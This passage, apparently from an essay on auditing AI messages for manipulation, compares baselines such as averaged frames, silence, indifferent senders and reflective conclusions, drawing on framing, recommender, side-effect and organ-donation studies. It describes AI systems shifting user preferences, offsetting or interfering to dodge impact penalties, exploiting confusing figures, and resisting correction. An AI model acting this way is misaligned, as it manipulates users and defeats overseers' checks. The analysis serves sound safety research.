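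A message that gives both frames at once still has to put one of them first, so the auditor has to choose an order. The combined version in the Chinese experiment mentioned survivors before deaths when it described the operation, and deaths before survivors when it described the next five years. Two frames can be ordered in two ways, and four frames in 24.

Kreiner and Gamliel (2015), in *Looking at Both Sides of the Coin*, say recent studies have found that stating both outcomes can moderate framing effects on how favourably people judge something. They point out that most of this research used written messages. Listeners can't go back over a spoken message and must rely on memory, so the second frame may do less to correct the first. An auditor who tests a written baseline might therefore get the wrong answer for an AI system that speaks to people. Gamliel and Kreiner, in *Is a picture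 worth a thousand words*, similarly distinguish whether a message shows one outcome or both from whether it uses words or pictures. A baseline that shows both frames can thus take many forms, and people may respond to them differently.

Some presentations can't be combined. A message can give both the number of survivors and the number of deaths, but it can't be both cheerful and grave in every sentence, or list both surgery and radiation first. Putting a cheerful version and a grave version side by side would produce a document that no patient would normally receive. For tone and order, the auditor has to measure each version separately.

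### How weights and lists determine an average

An auditor can include any testable presentation in an average, but has to decide how to weight each one. Suppose the survival wording has weight p and the mortality wording has weight 1 − p. With the 1982 figures, the average is 0.58 + 0.17p. The presentation effect is then 0.17(1 − p) for the survival wording and −0.17p for the mortality wording.

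An auditor could plausibly weight each wording by how often doctors use it. If nine doctors in ten use the survival wording, it has an effect of 0.017 and the mortality wording has an effect of −0.153. These weights make sense if the auditor wants to know how an AI system's message differs from what patients usually hear. They don't help to decide whether doctors themselves influence patients unduly, because a common wording pulls the average towards itself and so looks nearly neutral.

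Equal weights make the result depend on which wordings the auditor includes. If the auditor adds "90 of 100 come through the operation" and patients respond to it exactly as they do to "90 of 100 survive", the average of the three wordings is 69.3%. The effect of the survival wording then changes from 0.085 to 0.057, and that of the mortality wording from −0.085 to −0.113, although neither message has changed. The auditor could prevent this by grouping similar wordings and giving each group equal weight, but someone would have to decide whether "10 of 100 die" belongs in the same group as "the operation carries a 10% risk of death".

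The Geneva figures show that changing the auditor's list of descriptions can reverse the sign of an effect. Of the doctors who read the death rates, 68.3% rated the new drug as better. If the list contains only the death rates and the survival rates, the average is 60.1%, and the death rates seem to favour the drug by 8 points. Adding the description "cuts deaths by a third" raises the average to 71.3%, and the death rates then seem to count against the drug by 3 points. Of the doctors who read that the drug extended survival by half, about 90% rated it as better. Adding that description too raises the average to about 76%, and the death rates seem to count against the drug by nearly 8 points.

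An average also guarantees that some presentations will come out on each side of zero. If A is the average response, then

Σ p(s) [Y(c, s) − A] = A − A = 0.

Unless readers respond to all the listed presentations in the same way, at least one must have a positive effect and at least one a negative effect. So if every presentation on the list exaggerates the benefits of a drug, the one that exaggerates least will seem to undersell the drug. This might have happened to the description of people escaping disease in the Norwegian experiment, if the later decision is the better guide.

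An average also includes responses based on misunderstandings. Macchi and Zulato's confusing and clearer death figures produced responses of 22.2% and 71.1%. The average, 46.7%, describes neither people who understood the figures nor people who didn't. An auditor should therefore test the presentations for comprehension first, and average only those that pass.

### The same dependence in other methods

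Social scientists have faced this problem in *conjoint experiments*, which show people profiles with several randomly chosen attributes. A respondent might choose between two political candidates who differ in age, party, profession and views on tax. Researchers then estimate how much one attribute, such as being a doctor, changes a candidate's chance of being chosen, averaging over the other attributes. They usually call this the *average marginal component effect*.

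The average depends on how often each combination of the other attributes appears. In an invented example, an auditor runs a similar experiment on messages about surgery and finds that the survival wording adds 17 points when the tone is calm but only 5 when it is alarming. The average effect is then 11 points for a collection in which half the messages are calm, and 15.8 points for one in which nine in ten are.

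Researchers who run conjoint experiments often make every value of an attribute equally likely. This simplifies estimation, but it can give a conservative candidate who wants much higher taxes as much weight as one who wants lower taxes. If they instead match the profiles to real candidates, the estimate describes elections in which such candidates stand. An auditor of an AI system could similarly weight each tone and wording by how often the system uses it, if the company's records show this. The resulting estimate would describe how much a phrase matters in that system's own messages, but it would be a poor basis for judging whether the system's usual style is manipulative, for the same reason as with the doctors.

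Whole texts are harder to work with than profiles because their features don't vary independently. Polite messages may also be longer and contain more explanations, so a simple comparison of polite and blunt messages would mix the effect of politeness with the effects of these other features. A researcher can adjust for the other features, or use a language model to change only the politeness, provided the model leaves the rest unchanged. The researcher must still choose which texts to average over, because politeness might have one effect in replies to customers and another in letters about cancer.

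Methods for explaining neural networks also need a baseline. One of them, *integrated gradients*, divides credit for a network's output among the parts of its input, such as the pixels of a photograph. It moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x. The credit for each part i is the difference x_i − x′_i multiplied by the average sensitivity of the output to that part along that line. The credits add up to the difference between the network's outputs for x and x′.

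A tiny network that multiplies two numbers outputs 1 for the input (1, 1). Against the baseline (0, 0), each number gets half the credit for that output. Against the baseline (1, 0), the second number gets all of it, because the first is the same in the input and the baseline. For images, people often use a black picture as the baseline. Black pixels then get no credit, even if the network recognised a black cat by its fur.

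Averaging over many baselines, such as a random sample of other photographs, avoids this blind spot, but the credits then depend on which photographs are in the sample. If most of them show black cats, the fur will again get little credit. Similarly, an auditor who averages over a list of presentations will measure a small presentation effect for a message that resembles them.

### Drawing a frame at random

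One advantage of choosing a frame at random, rather than letting the speaker choose, is that the choice leaks no information. If a hospital tosses a coin to decide between "90 of 100 survive" and "10 of 100 die", the result can't depend on whether the surgeon is good. Patients might still draw conclusions about the surgeon from the frame, so the hospital can tell them about the coin toss.

A randomly chosen frame may still influence people who know it was chosen at random. A patient who knows that a coin flip selected the sentence about deaths may still imagine dying or feel the outcome as a loss. Ordinary framing experiments can't show how much of the effect would remain with this knowledge, because researchers don't usually tell participants that their frame was assigned at random.

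An auditor could estimate the effect of what readers infer from the speaker's choice of wording by telling some readers that a coin selected it. Y*(c, s) denotes the response of readers who know this. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap between the two surgery wordings is 17 points among readers who don't know and 10 points among those who do. The auditor could reasonably attribute about 7 points to that inference and 10 to other effects of the wording. Some readers may forget or disbelieve the announcement, which would make 7 points an underestimate.

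The expected response to an announced draw is Σ p(s) Y*(c, s), which may differ from the ordinary average, Σ p(s) Y(c, s). The two averages are equal if knowing that a coin chose the wording weakens the survival and mortality wordings by the same amount. They differ if patients usually draw strong conclusions when a doctor mentions deaths but weak ones when the doctor mentions survivors.

An auditor who picks one frame by coin toss for the whole audit could pass or fail thousands of messages because of that toss. It is better to draw a new frame for each reader in the comparison group, so that the group's response approaches the average across frames. Random draws are most useful when there are too many frames to test them all, for example when a language model can word the same facts in thousands of ways. The auditor can then test a random sample, and the sampling error shrinks with the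 square root of the number of wordings sampled. If responses to different wordings have a standard deviation of 8.5 points, as in the equally weighted 1982 pair, the error is typically about 8.5 points with one draw and about 1.7 with the average of 25. The choice of model still determines which wordings the auditor samples from.

Flipping a coin to choose the wording is fair to patients in that each has the same chance of getting either one, but their decisions still depend on which one they get.

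### Random recommendations

A recommender system chooses both what people see and how they see it, so a random baseline covers content as well as presentation. Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations as a substitute for an unobservable ideal, in which the user can access all the available content and process it without a recommender's help. They called the resulting changes *natural preference shifts*.

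They tested the idea on simulated users, who tended to adopt preferences that the recommender made easy to satisfy. To measure how far a recommender had moved these users, Carroll and colleagues took the items that users chose under it and scored them twice. One score used the preferences that users had developed with this recommender, and the other used the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The difference is large if the items appeal to users only because the recommender has changed them. The results were as follows, with the difference calculated from the two published scores:

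| Recommender | Score by developed preferences | Score by natural preferences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Long-term, with penalties for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but users who had seen random items would, on balance, have disliked what it led people to choose. Adding the penalties reduced engagement by about 30% and almost eliminated the difference.

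Carroll and colleagues also used a cruder baseline, users' initial preferences. The differences were then 7.57, 3.72 and −0.93, so in this simulation the choice of baseline changed the amounts but not the ranking of the three recommenders. (The negative figure means that the items suited users' initial preferences better than their later ones.) The penalised recommender's training averaged each item's scores under users' current, initial and natural preferences, with equal weights, which Carroll and colleagues describe as a way of hedging their bets about what to value.

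The two baselines differ because users' preferences changed under random recommendations. The preferences started out similar and drifted away from the point that the two unpenalised recommenders pushed them towards. Users still respond to the random items they see, although calling this drift "natural" suggests that it would have happened without any influence.

Farquhar and colleagues saw the same kind of drift under random recommendations in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked on a recommendation became more likely to return, and users became more interested in the kinds of article they saw. Training recommenders with path-specific objectives slowed the drift compared with ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Using a random recommender to supply the default worked slightly better than two simpler methods. Preferences still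 moved faster under accurate recommendations than under random ones, because an accurate system shows people the same topic more often.

Random recommendations can change preferences even if they cover every topic equally. Suppose a user's interest is 0.7 in sport and 0.3 in politics. Seeing an article on either topic adds 0.1 to the interest in it, and the two numbers are then rescaled to add up to 1. After one article on each, the interests are 0.8/1.2 = 0.67 and 0.4/1.2 = 0.33. With enough articles, the user will end up almost equally interested in both. An auditor who treated this shift as natural would conclude that a recommender that left the user's interests at 0.7 and 0.3 had interfered.

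Both simulations assume that people's preferences respond to what they see, so neither can show how strongly random recommendations affect real users. An experiment could measure that, but the researchers would first have to decide what to randomise. If 80 of a site's 100 articles are about politics and the rest cover nine other topics, picking articles at random shows users politics 80% of the time. Picking a topic at random, then an article within it, shows them politics 10% of the time.

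## Comparing with silence or with a sender who has no stake

An auditor can write a plain wording, a table of risks or a list of frames and test it on readers. Other baselines are defined by the sender rather than the text. If an AI system tells a patient about an operation, the auditor can compare its message with saying nothing, or with what a sender would write if they didn't care which treatment the patient chose.

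### Silence

Max Harms, a researcher who wants AI systems to accept correction from the people they work for, proposed silence as a baseline in 2024. His formula compares a person's values V under the AI's actual policy π with the values that person would have under π₀, the policy of doing nothing. The AI loses points as the probability distribution P(V | π) moves away from P(V | π₀). Harms offered this as a stopgap because he didn't know how to define the difference between manipulation and good counsel. He acknowledged that it would discourage an AI from helping people revise their values in ways they would welcome, even by talking about the history of philosophy.

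Steven Byrnes's *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) reviews this and other attempts to define manipulation. Byrnes thinks Harms understated the problem, because plain true facts also change what people want. A patient who wanted surgery may stop wanting it after learning how many people die from it. Harms replied that he meant only ultimate values, not plans. In his view, the AI may tell a person that a shop is closed, which changes their plan to go there, but it shouldn't change how much they care about pigs by telling intense stories about pigs' suffering. Byrnes then added a note that his objection might be overstated.

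Harms's reply makes the proposal more plausible as a limit on an AI's behaviour, but it doesn't help someone auditing the surgery message. Patients who read about survivors and patients who read about deaths presumably have the same ultimate values, such as living long and avoiding pain. An audit that counts only those values would therefore ignore the 17-point gap between the two wordings, and one that also counts choices would again be open to Byrnes's objection.

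A little arithmetic shows why. Let Y(∅) be the response of people who receive no message. The difference a message makes compared with silence is then

Y(c, s) − Y(∅) = [Y(c, s) − Y(c, b)] + [Y(c, b) − Y(∅)],

which is the presentation effect plus the effect of giving people the content in presentation b. Silence removes the content along with the presentation, so a comparison with silence measures total influence. To divide that total, the auditor still has to choose a b.

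Comparing a message with silence, like any test of whether readers change their minds, measures the combined effect of the facts and the wording, and the two can cancel out. If 75% of patients would choose surgery when told nothing, and 75% still chose it after reading the survival wording, that wording would seem to have no influence, even if the facts had turned patients away from surgery and the wording had drawn them back. A system that earns a point for every surgery could therefore pass the audit by wording bad news so that nobody reacts to it.

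Harms has acknowledged a further fault in the formula. If a salesman would have talked the patient into an operation and an AI exposes his tricks, the formula counts that protection as interference, because the patient no longer wants what they would have wanted without the AI.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses a similar comparison but tolerates some influence. It measures how far a person's preferences under the AI's policy depart from those under a reference policy, and it limits both the shift in a single step and the total shift. It says the right reference depends on the person's culture and stage of development. These limits would stop a system from remaking someone's preferences quickly. But a small, well-aimed trick could stay within them, even though an honest answer about a serious risk could shift preferences all the way to the limit.

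### Doing nothing as a baseline for side effects

Researchers who study side effects faced the same choice of baseline earlier and worked it out formally. They wanted to stop an AI agent from doing needless damage on the way to its goal, such as breaking a vase that stands on the shortest route across a room, without listing every kind of damage in advance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, analyse a common remedy, which is to penalise the agent for changing the world. At each step the agent receives

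r − β · d(w, w′),

where r is the reward for its task, w the actual state of the world, w′ a baseline state, d a measure of how far w has moved from w′, and β the weight of the penalty. Much depends on what the designers use as w′.

With the *starting-state baseline*, w′ is the world as it was when the agent began. This works if only the agent ever changes anything. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer. The agent takes the dish off the belt because nobody could restore the starting state once the customer ate the sushi. It does this even though it could reach its own goal just as fast without touching the dish. They call this *interference*.

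For a message, the starting state is what the reader thought before the conversation. In a ten-minute experiment this is nearly the same as Y(∅), but over a month a patient will talk to friends and read leaflets. An AI penalized whenever her opinion differs from what it was at the start would have an incentive to keep the leaflets from her. Carroll and colleagues, who extended the idea of a baseline from side effects to people's preferences, call initial preferences a very crude choice because people routinely change their preferences anyway.

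With the *inaction baseline*, w′ is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline causes a problem when an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. In the world without the agent the vase is broken, so the agent is penalized at every step the vase stays whole. At 0.1 per step with eight steps remaining, the total penalty for keeping the vase safe is 0.8. The agent scores higher if it collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*, and it appeared in their simulations whenever the penalty for moving the vase was above zero.

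Harms's formula has the same weakness over a long conversation. Suppose an AI earns a reward for answering a patient's question about the death rate from surgery, and the answer makes her less willing to have it. The AI then loses points as long as she remains better informed than she would have been if it had stayed silent. It can stop losing points by talking her back into her old opinion.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to remove this incentive. It compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase, and afterwards the safe vase is part of the baseline. In its simplest form, this comparison misses delayed damage. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling by the next step, so its breaking counts as something that would have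 happened anyway. Designers therefore simulate the future after the action and the future after doing nothing, and immediately penalize the agent for the difference.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found a remaining fault. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. Once the agent is outside, a broken vase is the expected result of doing nothing, so the agent has no reason to close the door.

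The same problem can arise within a conversation. Suppose an AI sends a patient the cumulative death figures that many of Macchi and Zulato's participants misread. It predicts that she will add them up wrongly and refuse surgery, and it is penalized for that. From then on, she will refuse if the AI says nothing, so her refusal becomes the baseline. A second message explaining that the later totals include the earlier deaths would change her mind again, so the AI would be penalized further for sending it but not for staying silent.

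Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that the field needs a new baseline that prevents bad offsetting but still allows the good kind. They suggest that an agent should undo things it did only as a means, such as opening the door, but not the results for which somebody set the task, such as the vase being safe. In the patient's case, the AI should undo the confusion its table caused but not the patient's knowledge of the death rate. To apply this rule, a designer must already have decided which part of the patient's response came from the content and which from the way the AI put it, so the side-effects research can't supply that distinction for messages.

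Turner and colleagues observe that each baseline rests on a different assumption about how the world came to suit people's goals. The starting-state baseline assumes that things were well arranged when the agent began, and the inaction baseline assumes that they would develop well without it. The stepwise baseline assumes that people and other processes keep adjusting to what the agent does. An auditor who chooses silence similarly assumes that the patient would have reached a reasonable opinion without the AI. That may be true of a patient with a good doctor, but it is less likely for one who was going to rely on an advertisement.

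### When silence misleads

Lindner and colleagues also point out that doing nothing isn't always safe. A cleaning robot that stops does no harm, but if an agent driving a car on a motorway does nothing, the car will probably crash. The stepwise baseline is especially bad here because it assumes the agent lets go of the wheel while the car is moving. Designers could write a safe default by hand, but this takes expert knowledge and a lot of time. Lindner and colleagues regard the general problem as open.

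They want a baseline to represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) want it to represent only what happens by default. In their view, doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but these aren't the agent's side effects because the agent doesn't cause them. Which view is right seems to depend on whether other people rely on the agent to act. A pharmacist who hands a patient a drug without mentioning its dangers has arguably implied that it is safe, whereas a passer-by who says nothing has not influenced her.

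The pharmacist's silence is evidence by the same rule that makes a choice of frame evidence. Imagine a hospital system that warns patients in 90% of the cases where a new drug would react badly with their other medicines, and never warns them otherwise. A patient thinks there is a 20% chance of a bad reaction. If she hears nothing, her estimate should fall to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.02 / 0.82,

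or about 2.4%. If the hospital then switches off the warnings for one profitable drug without telling anyone, patients who take that drug will still drop to 2.4%, although for them the silence carries no information and the risk is still 20%.

An auditor who uses silence as the baseline can't detect this. The hospital's message is silence, so its measured influence is Y(∅) − Y(∅), which is zero whatever patients come to believe. An honest warning would move a patient's belief from 2.4% to near certainty, so the auditor would measure a very large influence.

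Part of the trouble is that "doing nothing" can mean two things. Lindner and colleagues note that an early proposal compared the world with one in which the agent had never been switched on. They distinguish this from a world in which the agent is present but inactive, because its presence can affect others. A patient whose hospital had never had a warning system would still think the risk was 20%. Against that baseline, the missing warning has an effect of about −18 percentage points, which is the result an auditor would want. This baseline is harder to measure, though, because people who have lived with a warning system for years can't easily report what they would think without one.

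### A sender with no stake

A sender who is indifferent to the reader's choice is a better comparison than silence in one respect, because this sender still delivers the content. The baseline b is the presentation this sender would have used for the same content c. The sender resembles the trusted policy that Farquhar and colleagues suggest for supplying default values, except that the sender only has to be indifferent to the outcome.

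The baseline of a sender with no stake fits definitions of manipulation that refer to the sender's goals. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. Without such an objective, the system would have nothing to steer the user towards, so the wording it would use in that case seems a natural standard for judging the wording it does use.

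A simple model makes the idea precise. Let q(s) be how well a presentation serves the sender's other purposes, such as being brief and clear, and let k be how much the sender gains when the reader chooses surgery. The sender picks the s that maximises

q(s) + k · Y(c, s).

The baseline is the presentation this sender would pick if k were zero. With invented q values of 0.60 for the mortality wording and 0.55 for the survival wording, a sender with no stake writes about deaths. A sender with k = 1 writes about survivors, because 0.55 + 0.75 = 1.30 is greater than 0.60 + 0.58 = 1.18. The presentation effect is then 0.17, and the sender's stake fully explains it. If q were the same for both wordings, a sender with no stake might use either, and the auditor would again have to average them.

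To estimate b, an auditor could give a language model the facts and no goal beyond stating them, collect many of its answers, and take the average of readers' responses to them. But the auditor can easily give the model a goal by accident. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) compared manipulative AI agents with a "neutral" one instructed to give unbiased help and reassurance while optimising for the user's benefit. Optimising for the user's benefit gives the agent a stake in what the user chooses. If it rates surgery as better for the patient, wording that makes surgery attractive serves its goal. The comparison therefore shows how a manipulative adviser differs from a benevolent one. Removing that instruction would help, but a model trained on people's ratings may still favour wording that pleases readers.

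An auditor with access to the training process could do better by training three copies of a system. The first would earn a point for each surgery, the second would earn a point for each course of radiation, and the third would earn the same amount whatever the patient chose. If all three described the operation the same way, their stakes would not explain the wording. If only the copy with equal rewards used a different wording from the hospital's system, that wording would be a good candidate for b. The auditor would need to know only what each copy earned points for, not what goals the copies learned.

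Another sign that a sender has a stake, proposed in a comment on Byrnes's review, is that the outcome doesn't depend on who the reader is. A counsellor's clients reach different conclusions because they started with different values, while a manipulator adapts the arguments to each person so that everyone reaches the same one. Suppose that after reading an indifferent sender's message, 90% of patients who care most about the long run choose surgery, compared with 30% of those who most fear dying in the operation. If the hospital's message raises these shares to 92% and 80%, it has removed most of the difference that the patients' values made. This test needs no baseline wording, but it works only where people have reason to disagree. Nearly everyone who learns that their building is on fire chooses to leave, and the commenter concedes that good advice should sometimes bring people to the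 same answer.

### A sender with bad habits and no motive

A sender with no stake can still write badly. A clerk who gains nothing from either treatment might copy confusing cumulative death figures from an old leaflet because the clinic has always used it. If the clerk's table is the baseline b and patients respond as Macchi and Zulato's students did, the table has a presentation effect of zero and Macchi and Zulato's clearer version has one of almost 0.49, so the clearer version is the one that looks manipulative.

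A defender of this baseline can accept that the clerk misleads patients but deny that the clerk manipulates them, just as a person who gives wrong directions by mistake hasn't lied. On this view, the baseline is meant to measure what a motive adds to a message, and an auditor worried about confusion should test comprehension separately.

The reply doesn't cover a sender who has a motive and shares the bad habit. Suppose a radiotherapy company's AI finds that the clerk's table makes patients refuse surgery, and uses it for that reason. An indifferent sender would have used the same table, so the measured effect is still zero, although the company is deliberately exploiting a misunderstanding. The opposite result is also hard to accept, since a hospital shouldn't have to defend itself for writing more clearly than a careless clerk. An auditor could require the imagined sender to be competent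 as well as indifferent, but would then need a standard of good explanation, such as how accurately readers can state the death rates, and that standard would largely determine the choice of b.

Byrnes doubts that anyone can be both competent and indifferent. He sees a lot of merit in the idea that an AI should give people relevant information without aiming at what they end up wanting, and says it fits common intuitions about manipulation well. But he thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover new and surprising truths and explain them to people. To explain something difficult, an AI has to notice where the listener is confused, work out why, and try another approach. It therefore has to care whether the listener understands, so it is aiming at a state of the listener's mind. Since beliefs affect desires, it is also indirectly aiming at what the listener will want.

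Given this argument, indifference to the reader is a bad standard, but it is less clear that indifference to the reader's choice is. Another commenter suggests that an AI could aim for people to understand the evidence and arguments fully, and be indifferent to what they conclude. This seems possible for the surgery message. The AI can keep explaining until the patient can say how many people die in the operation and how many are alive after five years, and then stop, whichever treatment she prefers. In the model above, q(s) would include her understanding, and k would still be zero.

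Understanding is harder to test where people disagree about what counts as understanding. An AI that is convinced by an argument may treat a listener's refusal to accept it as a sign that she hasn't followed it, and keep explaining until she agrees. Its designers would have to specify a test that someone who rejects the conclusion could pass, such as stating the argument in a form its supporters accept. Byrnes's worry applies most strongly to the novel and unintuitive ideas he has in mind, for which nobody may yet know how to write such a test.

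### What the reader would conclude after long reflection

Byrnes also discusses using as a baseline what the person would eventually work out alone, given unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. This baseline doesn't depend on the text or the sender. By this standard, an AI is giving counsel if it pushes people towards that conclusion and manipulating them if it pushes them away from it. Unlike a baseline of silence, it doesn't penalize an AI for changing people's minds with true information.

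Let R be the share of patients who would choose surgery after such reflection. A message counts as counsel, on average, if Y(c, s) is closer to R than Y(∅) is. Suppose 50% would choose surgery if told nothing. If R is 65%, both of the 1982 wordings count as counsel, since 75% and 58% are closer to 65% than 50% is. If R is 40%, both count as manipulation. The verdict depends on R, which nobody has observed, and may be the same for both wordings.

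The standard also doesn't account for how a message persuades. If a patient would choose surgery on reflection, an AI that falsely tells her the operation is painless meets the standard, because it moves her toward that choice. An auditor could fail that message in the separate check on truth. But that check wouldn't catch a message that used accurate descriptions of dying from cancer to frighten her into surgery, which most people would probably still object to.

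Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering but has several doubts. Reflection may have no well-defined result, and a person with infinite time to think might go mad. Some people might never arrive at true beliefs, however long they thought. An AI that followed people's imagined conclusions might also resist correction from those people as they are now. He wonders whether the idea is a way to define manipulation or a different, more ambitious goal for AI, which is to learn what people value. It also faces a practical obstacle in his own research, because he knows of no training method that would reliably give an AI such an abstract motive.

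One reason the result may be undefined is that it can depend on the order of a person's experiences. Another comment on the review describes an idea from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, using the example of how much somebody cares for cats compared with dogs. Each experience moves her attitude one way or the other, the first by 1/2, the next by 1/4, then 1/8 and so on. An AI that chose the experiences could bring her to any point within 1 of where she started, and every route would be a kind of reflection.

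The proposal is to let all the possible future versions of the person judge what the AI does, not only the version that its action would produce. If experiences that would move her towards cats and towards dogs are equally likely, her possible final attitudes average out to her present one, so the AI has little room to steer her. But if one experience would move her towards cats by 1 and none would move her towards dogs, the average depends on how likely she is to have that experience. If the probability is 1/2, the average is 1/2 closer to cats than her present attitude. Somebody has to set that probability, just as an auditor who averages over wordings has to set the weights.

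A more practical approach replaces infinite reflection with a slow process that people trust. One commenter starts from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that, roughly, a person who knew what she would later believe should believe it now. The principle fails for some beliefs, such as those she will form when drunk or deceived. The commenter calls a change of mind *legitimate* if the principle holds for it. Many people refuse heroin although they know they would want more afterwards, because they don't regard that change as legitimate. The proposal is to train a fast AI to predict the outcome of a slow, legitimate process.

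For the surgery message, researchers might recruit several hundred patients and give each of them a month with the figures in both wordings, meetings with a surgeon and a radiotherapist, and time with people who have had each treatment. A model could learn to predict their final choices from what they said at the start, and its predictions for new patients would estimate R. Researchers can at least do this, and patients can say whether they trust it. The researchers would still have to decide whether patients met the surgeon or the radiotherapist first.

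## How the baseline decides what is counted as manipulation

The choice of baseline would matter little if people responded to all baselines in much the same way. Organ donation is a useful test because researchers have measured how many people agree to donate under three kinds of form. The first treats people as non-donors unless they opt in, the second treats them as donors unless they opt out, and the third, called *active choice*, preselects nothing and requires an answer.

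### Three ways to ask about organ donation

In 2003, the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. Of those who had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% of those who had to opt out and 79% of those who had to choose without a default.

Let c be the question about donating, s the arrangement of the form, and Y the percentage who agree. The table shows the presentation effect of each arrangement, in percentage points, measured against each of four baselines.

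| Baseline | Opt-in | Active choice | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in (42%) | 0 | +37 | +40 |
| Active choice (79%) | −37 | 0 | +3 |
| Opt-out (82%) | −40 | −3 | 0 |
| Mean of opt-in and opt-out (62%) | −20 | +17 | +20 |

Suppose an auditor flags any arrangement that moves the response more than 10 points from the baseline. The auditor flags opt-out and active choice if the baseline is opt-in, but only opt-in if the baseline is active choice. If the baseline is the mean, the auditor flags all three, including active choice, which preselects nothing.

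The groups were small, with 54 people in the opt-in group and 46 in the active choice group. The 95% confidence interval around the three-point difference between opt-out and active choice runs from about −12 to +18 points, so the experiment can't show whether these two arrangements differ. The forms also differ slightly in content, because people given a default learn what will happen if they do nothing. This probably mattered little in an imaginary scenario where one click changed the answer, but under a real law the default would determine what happens to everyone who never fills in the form.

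### Whether the gaps appear in later experiments

Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, repeated the experiment with 1,446 Americans. 62.5% agreed under opt-in, 69.7% under active choice and 73.5% under opt-out. The order was the same, but the gap between opt-in and opt-out shrank from 40 points to 11. With the same 10-point threshold, an auditor who used opt-in as the baseline would still flag opt-out, but one who used active choice, or the mean of 68%, would now flag nothing.

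Both experiments used an imaginary decision, but Kessler and Roth (2025) studied real decisions in *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation*. They connected their software to the Massachusetts donor registry, so people who agreed to donate were registered immediately. Of their 1,043 participants, 377 were not yet registered. Some of these people could tick a box to join (opt-in), and others had to choose between joining and not joining (active choice). The registration rate was 2 to 4 percentage points lower under active choice than under opt-in, a difference well within the range of chance.

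Kessler and Roth also looked at driving licence offices. California switched from an opt-in question to a yes/no question in 2011, New York did so in 2013, and Hawaii switched in the opposite direction in 2014. California's registration rate fell by 2 to 5 points relative to other states, but Hawaii's seems to have fallen too. Across all three changes, the estimated effect was almost exactly zero. Kessler and Roth didn't test opt-out, because American law requires donors to state their agreement.

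So for real registrations in these places, it makes little difference whether an auditor uses opt-in or active choice as the baseline, although the 2003 figures suggested a difference of 37 points. Answers to hypothetical questions don't show how much the choice of baseline matters. Even a real action may be the wrong one to measure. Steffel and colleagues describe an experiment with 4,005 British adults in which a preticked box led 53% more people to visit the registration website than an empty one, but fewer than 1% of all participants completed a registration.

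The Massachusetts experiment also varied the content by showing some participants in its first wave a list of the organs a donor can give. Among those not yet registered, the list raised registrations by about 12 percentage points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. So the added information may have influenced people more than the arrangement of the question did.

Active choice still has a default in the background, although it can seem an attractive baseline because it appears to have none. Steffel and colleagues point out that somebody who doesn't answer will usually not become a donor. New York's new form offered "skip this question" as the alternative to "yes". An auditor must decide how to count people who don't answer. In a Dutch survey of 2,069 adults that offered "don't know" as an answer, consent was 64% higher under opt-out than under opt-in if the researchers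 counted "don't know" as accepting the default, and 24% higher if they left those people out.

Not registering also means something different under active choice than under opt-in. Kessler and Roth asked 803 people whether relatives should donate the organs of somebody who had not registered. If the dead person had left an opt-in box empty, 38.1% said yes. If the dead person had selected "I do not want to register", 26.7% said yes. Active choice therefore shows more clearly what people want, which gives an auditor a reason to prefer it regardless of its effect on registrations.

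### What changes when the baseline changes

A little algebra separates the conclusions that depend on the baseline from those that don't. Let E_b(s) be the presentation effect Y(c, s) − Y(c, b). For two presentations of the same content,

E_b(s₁) − E_b(s₂) = Y(c, s₁) − Y(c, s₂).

The term Y(c, b) appears in both effects and cancels. In every row of the table above, opt-out is 40 points higher than opt-in. An auditor therefore doesn't need a baseline if they only want to know whether the new version of a hospital's AI system pushes surgery harder than the old version when both give the same facts.

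Replacing the baseline b with b′ adds the same amount, Y(c, b) − Y(c, b′), to every effect. This can change an effect's sign and size, as well as which presentation looks worst. Opt-out has the largest effect when the baseline is opt-in, but opt-in has the largest effect when the baseline is active choice.

Suppose an auditor flags a message if the response to it differs from the baseline's response by more than a threshold t in either direction. If the responses to two baselines differ by D, and D is smaller than t, the choice between them can change the result only for messages with effects between t − D and t + D in size. In the 2023 replication, opt-in and active choice differed by 7.2 points. With a threshold of 10 points, choosing one over the other would not change the result for any message with an effect below 2.8 or above 17.2 points. With the 2003 figures, D is 37 points, so a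 message with an effect of 45 points against one baseline could have an effect of only 8 against the other and pass.

### Comparing messages with different content

The cancellation fails when the messages have different content, because the baseline term is then different for each message. Suppose a regulator wants to know which of two clinics words its messages more manipulatively. One offers a heart operation that kills 10 patients in 100, and the other a knee operation that kills 1 in 1,000. The regulator measures how many patients choose each operation after reading the clinic's own message and after reading each of two plain wordings, with these invented results:

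| | Clinic's message | Plain mortality wording | Plain survival wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart operation | 70% | 50% | 66% |
| Knee operation | 80% | 70% | 71% |

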